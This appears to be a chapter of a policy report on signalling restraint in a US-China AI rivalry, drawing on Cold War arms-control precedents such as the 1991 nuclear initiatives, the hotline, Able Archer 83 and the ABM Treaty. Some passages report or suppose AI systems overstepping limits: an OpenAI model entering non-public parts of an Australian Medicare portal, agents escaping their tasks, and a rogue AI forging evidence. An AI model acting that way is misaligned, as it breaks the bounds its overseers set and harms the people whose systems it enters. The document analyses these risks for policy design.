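The fastest response to a unilateral step came three years later. On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched theatre nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for a regional war, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He would do this whatever Moscow did. By the end of the next day, no American bomber was on alert for the first time in over 30 years, according to Koch (2012) in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. On 5 October, Gorbachev responded by promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch (2018) in a brief of the same title.

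Conditions for the offer were unusually good. The two governments had signed a treaty on long-range weapons in July, both had largely finished modernising their arsenals, and both wanted to save money. Bush also feared for the safety of Soviet weapons after the failed coup against Gorbachev in August. He sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before announcing the offer on television. Even so, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior Soviet officials doubted the offer was genuine and needed persuading.

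The pledges had weaknesses too. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, notes that they were not legally binding and that neither side could verify them. The United States also implicitly kept the right to return the weapons to its ships in a crisis, when a rival would most want them gone. The episode shows that governments that already trust each other can disarm very quickly, but it is a weaker guide for the builder of a stabilization system. Bidgood and Revill's cases suggest that unilateral steps work better once weapons development has levelled off, and AI development has not.

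### Why Washington came to believe Gorbachev

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd explains the end of the Cold War as a series of costly signals. Gorbachev accepted the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, left Afghanistan, cut his army and finally let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. An expansionist Soviet Union would have been very unlikely to take these steps, so each one gave Western governments more reason to trust him.

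Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), attribute the retreat mainly to economic decline. Soviet growth had slowed while the costs of the arms race and the empire rose, and the country was largely cut off from the international production networks that were helping Western firms innovate. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, put military spending at 20 or 30% of Soviet output. If decline would have forced any Soviet leader to retreat, even a hostile one would have made the same cuts, so they revealed little about Gorbachev's intentions.

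The intelligence record suggests that decline was only part of the explanation. MacEachin had predicted that economic pressure would force Gorbachev to spend a smaller share of Soviet resources on the military, but dismissed reports of very large cuts as unfounded. The November estimate assumed that Moscow would bargain for something in return. Economic trouble explains why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army much better than it explains why he gave up the tanks in East Germany for nothing. Brooks and Wohlforth could reply that he had little left to bargain with. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because a state that can no longer afford to attack is less frightening whatever it wants.

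Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines which signals officials notice, using British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Leaders relied heavily on existing beliefs and personal impressions of the other side's leaders, while intelligence agencies paid most attention to military capabilities. American reactions to Gorbachev's 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons fit this pattern. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it propagandistic. Reagan, who had met Gorbachev two months earlier and wanted abolition himself, wrote in his diary that he had refused to dismiss it as a publicity stunt. A government trying to reassure a rival may therefore need visible military cuts to persuade the rival's analysts and personal meetings to persuade its leaders.

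Unlike Gorbachev's Soviet Union, a country with a commanding lead in AI would be growing stronger, so its rival could not attribute its restraint to weakness. But the rival would also have more reason to worry about what the leading country would do later.

### Whether such steps concede too much

Gorbachev's military cuts frustrated Soviet officers, and Savranskaya and Blanton link that frustration to the coup attempt of 1991. A government that restrained its AI programme would also be accused of giving an adversary something for nothing. Patell and Guest answer that the government benefits too, because it gives up the ability to crush its rival in exchange for a lower risk of war. They worry that a rival might learn to demand further concessions, and would limit the government's promises to reasonable matters such as respect for other states' sovereignty.

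The danger is smaller if the sender chooses steps that leave it safe even when the rival cheats. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States destroyed its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. A Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons. The United States lost little, because Nixon's advisers had put a low value on the weapons and it still had its nuclear deterrent. The builder of a stabilization system could likewise give up tools for attacking power grids while keeping the ability to detect intrusions and repair the damage.

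### Laws on first use and secret weapons

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make it harder for a president to strike first. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who uses force without Congress's approval to report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Presidents have interpreted even these limits loosely. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". A new law could require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state.

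The law would cause some delay and limit the government's freedom of action, but this would hardly matter to an honest defender if replies to an attack were exempt. The law would show that opposition to a first strike went beyond the current president, and a successor would have to repeal or defy it. However, a hostile government could use the law's definitions to evade it. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run cyberattack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The president could also call the attack a covert action and, in "extraordinary circumstances", tell only eight congressional leaders. Congress could close this gap with fixed deadlines and wider notification, but none of the three reform bills that Patell and Guest discuss, from 2014, 2021 and 2023, became law. Such a law would also be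 almost worthless as a signal in a country whose legislature never opposes its leader.

The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs, some of which it discloses only to a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. Congress could forbid this level of secrecy for weapons that AI helped to invent. More people would then know about each weapon, which would make leaks more likely but would also mean more people could object to its use. The rival still wouldn't see the weapons, and a hostile government could label them as something other than AI-derived.

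A rule of this kind might also alarm the rival by suggesting that such weapons exist or soon will. Patell and Guest accept this risk because they think the rule would be only weak evidence of a breakthrough. Their argument is most convincing if the sender adopts the rule early and applies it to every new kind of strategic weapon. If the sender rushed the rule through just after a successful secret test, the rival might well guess that there had been a breakthrough.

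### A wait before using a stronger model

The AI developer Anthropic has begun to practise a kind of unilateral restraint. In November 2026, its head, Dario Amodei, published proposals for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to *AI*, a commentary on the essay (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

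A wait reduces the developer's lead and slows the process most likely to produce a decisive advantage, in which each model helps to build a better one. If a developer produced a major new model every 120 days and the wait stopped all work on the successor, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 50–75%. The real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

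Anthropic meant its delay as a safety measure. A foreign rival would learn little from it about American intentions, because a company seeking domination would also want time to make sure it controlled its models. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have seen the delay as much of a sacrifice. Still, a company's conduct can affect how a rival sees the company's government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

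A hostile developer could announce a wait and secretly keep using the model, or use an unfinished version that the rule did not cover. It could also declare the wait just after finishing a major project, as Reagan accused the Soviets of doing with their tests. Like the test moratorium, a voluntary wait can end whenever the developer chooses. A longer wait required by law would be harder to abandon, but outsiders would still need a way to see how the developer used its models internally.

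### Compute held abroad

The sender could also place some of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. It would keep using them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the sender attacked its rival. Patell and Guest prefer this to a deposit of money because the sender can leave the chips in escrow indefinitely. If it got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack.

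Under this arrangement, even an honest sender would have to trust the host with valuable hardware and accept a greater risk of espionage. Agreeing to it would show that the sender was willing to let someone else punish it. To deter an aggressor, though, the expected loss of chips would have to match the gain from domination, which was 50 in the earlier example. The chips would have to be worth 100 if the sender had an even chance of recapturing them, and 250 if it had an 80% chance. The host could make recapture less likely by destroying the chips as soon as it detected an attack, which would force the sender to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

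A hostile sender might also get around the arrangement by using the chips to develop a decisive weapon and then abandoning them, or by secretly building another data centre at home. The deposit would therefore have to be a large share of the sender's total compute, and the rival would need some idea of that total. If an honest sender ran its stabilization system on the chips abroad, the host could switch off the sender's defences. The sender would be safer keeping enough compute at home to run its defences and putting the chips it uses to train new models in escrow.

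### Automatic penalties for a first strike

A penalty could also take effect without anyone deciding to impose it. Patell and Guest describe a mechanism that would lock or destroy some of the sender's assets, for instance by cutting power to important military data centres, if it detected that the sender had struck first. They compare this to the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025 and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China disputed that this was valid. Even an automatic penalty can depend on whether other states accept the finding that triggers it.

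Installing such a mechanism would be a striking signal, because an aggressor would be putting its own weapons at risk. But an honest sender would also run a serious risk, because a rival or a rogue AI could forge evidence of a first strike to disable the sender's defences just before attacking. Letting officials cancel the penalty would reduce that danger, but it would also let an aggressor cancel it. A temporary lock instead of permanent destruction would make a false alarm less disastrous, but it would also be a weaker deterrent.

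A hostile sender could tamper with the sensors or build new systems without the mechanism. Patell and Guest suggest that building such systems could itself trigger the penalty, but something would still have to detect them. The penalty might also come too late for the victim, since an aggressor that won within hours might no longer need the assets it lost. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a mechanism today. A sender could start with a more modest mechanism, such as a temporary lock on the tools it uses to break into foreign networks. Its defences would then keep running if the alarm turned out to be false.

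## Giving advance notice and keeping a channel for incidents

A sender that gives up its most threatening tools can still frighten its rival by accident. Suppose a stabilization system starts a scheduled test in which thousands of AI agents probe networks for flaws. The rival's analysts see the activity coming from the sender's data centres and have perhaps an hour to decide whether it is an attack. If the sender had described the test to them the day before, they could compare the activity with the description.

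A notice like this is a confidence-building measure. It can keep a rival from mistaking a routine event for an attack, but it reveals almost nothing about long-term intentions. A government seeking domination would also send such notices, to avoid an accidental war before it was ready.

A notice calms the rival more if an attacker would find it hard to fake. Suppose that in a tense month the rival thinks 20% of such alarms would be real attacks. The sender announces 90% of its routine events, and an attacker would pass off half of its attacks as tests. An announced event then has a 12% chance of being an attack. If the notice includes details that the rival can check as the event unfolds, such as which networks the agents will touch and when they will stop, an attacker might be able to pass off only 10% of its attacks as tests. The chance then falls to about 3%. Unannounced events look more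 suspicious, with a 56% chance of being an attack without the checkable details and 69% with them.

### The hotline and the rules for warships

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his decisive letter of 28 October 1962 read out over Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link. It carried text because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech and give the reader time to think.

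The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that Soviet forces would not think the United States was entering the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance. When President Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan president.

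The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely, sometimes aiming their guns or colliding. The agreement banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, gave captains signals for explaining what they were doing, and required notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints.

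Serious incidents became less common after the agreement, and the meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended many other contacts. This is good evidence by the crisis test, but the agreement had limits. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed, over a dispute about rights rather than a misunderstanding. The agreement also left out submerged submarines, which both navies most wanted to hide, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993.

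### Troops and missiles

The main worry on land was that an army could use an exercise to prepare a surprise attack. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975, and the Stockholm Document of 1986 made military exercises in Europe more predictable. A 1988 agreement did the same for American and Soviet missile tests.

| Agreement | What states had to announce | Notice | How others could check |
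|---|---|---|---|
| **Helsinki, 1975** | Manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Observers, if the host chose to invite them |
| **Stockholm, 1986** | Activities with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Compulsory invitations to observers from 17,000 troops; short-notice inspections |
| **Missile launches, 1988** | Launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours | Each side's own satellites and radars |

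The Helsinki notices were voluntary, and they gave the least information during crises, when other states most needed it. In September 1981, during the political crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union held a huge exercise called Zapad-81 near the Polish border. It announced the exercise but left out the number of troops, and the United States called the omission a violation. Even a complete notice would not have reassured the Poles much, since the exercise was partly meant to intimidate them.

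The Stockholm agreement lowered the threshold for notice and doubled the notice period. It also let any signatory that doubted another's compliance demand an inspection, which the other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. Inspectors could enter the area within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours. The Soviet government had long dismissed such visits as spying, but in August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

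Inspections would have made an invasion force harder to hide, so accepting them was better evidence of peaceful aims than sending notices. But Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy, so it is hard to tell how much the inspections themselves reassured anyone.

The 1988 launch notification agreement has lasted longest. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, with relations at their worst in decades, it said it would keep giving launch notices. The notices benefit both sides because they make radar operators less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

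But a notice is useful only if it reaches the people watching for an attack. In January 1995, Norway informed Russia and other countries before launching a research rocket, but the warning did not reach Russia's radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin opened the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO headquarters staff practised the steps from conventional war to the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Tensions were already high. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. According to American intelligence, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert during the exercise and loaded nuclear bombs onto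 some aircraft.

Accounts differ on how near this came to war. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, but a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet intelligence recognised the exercise for what it was. The sceptics seem right that nobody in the Kremlin was about to order a strike. But Washington did not know at the time how alarmed Moscow was, and much of what it later learned came from a KGB officer spying for Britain.

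The Helsinki rule would not have helped, because it was based on the number of troops in the field and Able Archer moved very few. Soviet analysts were worried about the rehearsal of nuclear release, with its new codes and message formats. A notice has to cover whatever the rival fears, which may be hard to count.

### What an AI notice would contain

In a defensive AI buildup, the sender could announce four kinds of event. The longer notice periods below come from Stockholm, and the 24-hour rule comes from the launch agreement.

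| Event | When to give notice | What to tell the rival | What to keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A large training run** | 42 days before it starts | Approximate size, dates and purpose | Exact site, model design, training data |
| **A jump in capability** | Within days of confirming it, and before wide use | The field, the level on a shared scale, who will have access | Test questions, methods, flaws the model has found |
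| **Activation of an autonomous defensive system** | 42 days before it enters service; 24 hours before each live test | Which networks it acts on, what it may do without human approval, who can stop it | How it detects intruders, its own weak points |
| **An agent that escapes its task** | Within hours of discovery, then regular updates | What the agent was doing, where it went, how to recognise and block it | Unrepaired flaws, except those the victim must fix |

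Training runs are the easiest to schedule, but the threshold for notice would probably be a quantity of compute, which has the same weakness as counting troops. A developer can make an existing model much more capable without another large run, by using better methods or letting the model work longer on each problem. A rival could also learn from a notice when sabotage would do the most damage. The scheme therefore leaves out the exact site, though a rival with good satellites may already know it.

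A notice about capability would fill some of that gap, but both governments would need to measure capability on the same scale. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) explains that an American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Washington could hardly tell Beijing that a model had crossed the test's threshold without revealing something about where that threshold is. The two governments could write a separate, less sensitive test for these notices. There should be time to give notice, since the order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

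Activating a defensive system most resembles Able Archer, and the sender would need an exception for emergencies, because nobody can give 42 days' notice of a response to an attack. Under a similar exception in the Stockholm Document, exercises that came as a surprise to the troops themselves only had to be announced when they began. Its successor, the Vienna Document, kept the exception, and in February 2014 Russia called a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its forces were moving into Crimea. An AI agreement could limit how long an emergency activation lasts before the sender has to explain it, and let the rival ask for evidence of the attack that prompted it.

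The closest precedent for handling an escaped agent is a 1971 agreement that required Washington and Moscow to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that risked a nuclear explosion. A similar agreement would be useful now because, as Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, governments that distrust each other may have too little time and information to distinguish a technical failure from an attack. Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

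### Who should receive it

Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends a voluntary channel between civilian agencies. It would carry only technical facts, and the two sides would exchange regular non-emergency messages to stay in practice. The State Department could run the American side, since it already hosts a centre that exchanges nuclear notices with Moscow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government, would supply the expertise. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator.

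*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a second IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, would supplement the channel with a standing dialogue. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. The dialogue would be modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea, much as the Americans and Soviets did after 1972.

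Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes tend to disrupt military channels first. This makes sense for accidents at companies, but the people most likely to misread a stabilization system that blocks attacks by itself work in military warning centres. Notice of the Norwegian rocket launch stopped at a ministry and never reached such a centre. A civilian channel would therefore need a direct and regularly tested link to those centres. The dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose comes closer to this because it includes military subgroups.

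Both governments may also struggle to find the right people to answer alerts. The Asia Society briefing describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand advanced models have little power and those with power cannot evaluate the models. CAISI, for example, does not control whether a company releases a model. An official who understands an alert could still wait hours for someone who can act on it.

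### How governments ignore and abuse notices

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have failed in past crises. Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. A separate line between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. It went unused during the crisis over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023.

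China may see leaving calls unanswered as a useful way to show displeasure, and it has asked for concessions before joining earlier channels. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same accidents, so that neither gains by refusing to use the channel. That is plausible for a rogue agent that threatens everyone, but less so for notices about a stabilization system, which mainly help the side that is behind.

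A government could also use notices to collect intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommend AI safety talks partly because the talks would offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That published reasoning gives Chinese officials a reason to be guarded. Short, standardised notices would help by giving officials fewer chances to reveal something by accident or to probe for more.

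The most dangerous abuse of an incident channel would be to disguise an attack as an accident. If a state's AI agents broke into a rival's power grid, the state could report that they had escaped during a test, apologise and keep whatever access it had gained. A state that reports an accident should therefore have obligations, such as stopping the agents, handing over records of what they did in the victim's systems, and helping to remove anything they left behind. An honest state would find this embarrassing but tolerable, while an attacker would lose much of what it wanted from the attack. If a state kept reporting accidents in the same kind of network, its rival could reasonably stop believing the reports.

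### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel. They had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the American administration changed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. They want the new talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, with no bargaining over limits.

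Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. Within a week, after President Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel for a system that might act on military networks.

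The governments have published few details. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent was still saying that the two sides expected to establish the channel, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A week later, neither side had said who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

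Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that month that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural occasion to publish some rules.

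The arrangement could be of only limited use to a defensive AI buildup. It covers only incidents, so neither government has promised to announce a training run or the activation of a defensive system. It also grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. A dispute over tariffs could therefore interrupt the discussions meant to prevent a misunderstanding about AI.

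### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reported that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

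Australia is a close American ally. If the model had instead gotten into a Chinese ministry's database, Chinese officials might have discovered the intrusion themselves, traced it to a leading American AI company and concluded over the summer that it was espionage.

The incident channel might not have prevented this even if it had existed in June. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition keeps trivial reports out of the channel, but it would probably also exclude the Medicare breach. A better trigger for this purpose would be any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into another government's systems, however little harm it did, because the rival's suspicion depends on who entered and what they might have wanted.

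A government cannot warn another country about an incident that its own companies have not reported to it, and Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped. A rule could give a developer 24 hours after discovering a breach to tell its own government, and give the government a few more hours to alert the country affected. A developer could avoid a deadline that runs from discovery by not looking for breaches, so the rule would also have to require developers to check their records after any exercise in which a model might have reached the internet.

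Some owners will still delay, out of embarrassment or fear of blame. The Soviet Union announced the 1986 Chernobyl accident nearly three days after it happened, and only after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. A channel should therefore also let the victim ask questions. Under the Vienna Document, a state worried about unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. Ukraine did so in February 2022, as Russian troops gathered on its borders, and Russia did not answer. The deadline would have to be much shorter for AI, but a refusal to explain would be just as informative.

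## Setting hard limits on what the system can do

A hard limit takes some abilities away from the stabilization system altogether. It works before any damage is done, whereas an explanation comes too late for a rival that has already lost its power grid. With the limit in place, the rival depends less on the sender's intentions, because a sender that changes its mind must first break the limit.

A good limit removes the use that the rival fears and leaves the defence working. To find one, the sender can list the jobs the defence must do and the attacks the rival worries about, then look for something the attacks need and the jobs don't. For example, a system that repairs power-grid software has to find flaws but doesn't need to keep them secret. An attacker does, because a flaw is useless once the victim has repaired it. Requiring the system to report every flaw to the software's maker within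 a week would therefore deprive an aggressive sender of its stockpile of secret flaws, while taking little from an honest one. However, the rival can't easily check that the sender is following this rule, because it can't count the flaws the sender holds back.

The rival also needs time to react to a breach. Suppose the sender needs a time B to gain the forbidden ability once it starts to break the limit, while the rival needs a time D to detect the breach and a time R to respond. The limit protects the rival only if

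B > D + R.

If the sender could gain an ability only by building a data centre that takes 18 months, and the rival would notice after 6 months and need another 9 to respond, the rival would have 3 months to spare. If the sender could gain the same ability by retraining a model for three weeks, the rival could not respond in time even if it noticed on the first day.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

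The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, many officials believed that if either side was building a shield against missiles, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it instead of cutting its arsenal.

The treaty banned any defence of a whole country but let each side protect two small areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could hold up to 100 interceptors, the missiles that destroy incoming missiles, within a radius of 150 kilometres. In 1974 the two governments reduced the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but left that system inactive from 1976, according to a history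 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A hundred interceptors might stop a few missiles launched by accident, but they could not stop a superpower's retaliation.

The treaty also banned defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and it restricted radars. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar facing across the interior could guide interceptors to their targets. This rule gave the other side time to respond to a violation, since such radars "take years to build", according to an American statement of August 1988 reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). Interceptors were much easier to hide. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* noted that nobody could know how many a country had in storage without visiting its factories and depots.

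Each side relied on its own satellites and other sensors to check compliance with the treaty, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with complaints.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Cloud and the long northern nights had helped to hide several years of work. American analysts expected the radar to start operating in 1987, so Washington still had about four years to respond.

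The radar's purpose was ambiguous. CIA officials said it could give early warning of an American attack but could also supply data to a missile defence, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). Moscow insisted it was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet defence adviser Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar broke the treaty because it faced inwards, to cover a north-eastern approach for missiles. Moscow had probably wanted an early-warning radar in a convenient place. An American official said then that a legal site on the border would have cost only somewhat more.

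Washington could prove a violation without settling this question, since the treaty's rule covered where a radar stood and which way it faced. Correcting the violation took much longer. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Gorbachev dropped that condition in September 1989, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar "a clear violation". Dismantling began in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), seven years after the satellite had found the radar. A rival could not wait that long for a sender to correct a breach involving AI.

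### The dispute over laboratories at Reykjavik

SDI was a harder case because the two governments disagreed about which space-based defences the treaty banned them from testing. Under the Reagan administration's "broad" reading, the United States could develop and test defences based on new technologies, such as lasers, as long as it did not deploy them. Moscow held that the ban covered every space-based system.

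At the last session of their October 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, Reagan proposed to Gorbachev that neither side leave the treaty for ten years, that both eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, and that each then be free to deploy defences. The two men briefly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev, who did not believe Reagan's offer to share the shield, insisted that SDI research and testing stay inside laboratories for the ten years. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Reagan replied that his critics would accuse him of giving up SDI, and protested that the agreement was failing over a single word. Gorbachev said it was "a matter of principle", and the meeting ended without a deal.

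The word "laboratory" mattered because ten years of testing in space could leave the United States ready to deploy its weapons on the day the promise expired, by which time the Soviet Union would have destroyed its missiles. If the weapons stayed in the laboratory, the United States would still have years of testing ahead.

But "laboratory" was a poor boundary. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* collected hints of flexibility that Soviet officials and scientists gave in the following weeks. Roald Sagdeyev, the head of the Soviet space research institute, reportedly said that some tests could take place in orbit because scientists regarded manned space stations as laboratories. He also suggested that a laser's power could determine whether it was allowed. Another source spoke of agreeing on the number and kinds of tests outside laboratories. Any of these ideas would have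 given the negotiators something to measure, and they might have got further by discussing them before the summit.

Drawing on Soviet archives, Podvig found in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that two days after the summit the Soviet leadership asked for plans to defeat an American shield. By July 1987 it had a programme of relatively cheap countermeasures, including decoys, faster-burning missiles and weapons against satellites. This gave it the confidence to seek arms cuts without first limiting SDI, and it effectively dropped the issue later that year. It had also cancelled weapons experiments on a Soviet spacecraft, apparently because they would have undercut its position in the talks.

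Moscow never made the missile improvements that were the main part of the programme. According to Podvig, this was mainly because it was holding them in reserve in case the talks on cuts failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. This is good private evidence that the treaty reassured Moscow. It also suggests that a rival will accept looser limits once it knows it could counter a breach in time.

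### How the 1997 agreements separated two kinds of defence

After Iraq fired dozens of short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States became more interested in regional missile defences. The ABM Treaty allowed these defences, but it barred both sides from giving them the ability to stop strategic (long-range nuclear) missiles or testing them for that purpose. The treaty did not specify exactly what separated permitted defences from forbidden ones.

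The older rules of thumb for telling strategic missiles from regional ones no longer worked. In 1972 a Pentagon official had told the Senate that tests against targets faster than 2 kilometres per second would need a closer look. Negotiators at the time had also counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s China had a regional missile, the CSS-2, that could fly 3,500 kilometres and reached about 5 kilometres per second. Modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 kilometres per second. The American negotiators therefore proposed a limit of 5 kilometres per second for test targets, which would allow tests against missiles like the CSS-2 but not against strategic missiles.

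Russia wanted a limit of 3 kilometres per second for both the target and the interceptor. It argued that a defence might work against strategic missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. The United States refused to cap interceptor speed for every system. Its army's THAAD interceptor, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, would have met Russia's limit, but two navy designs had speeds of 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second.

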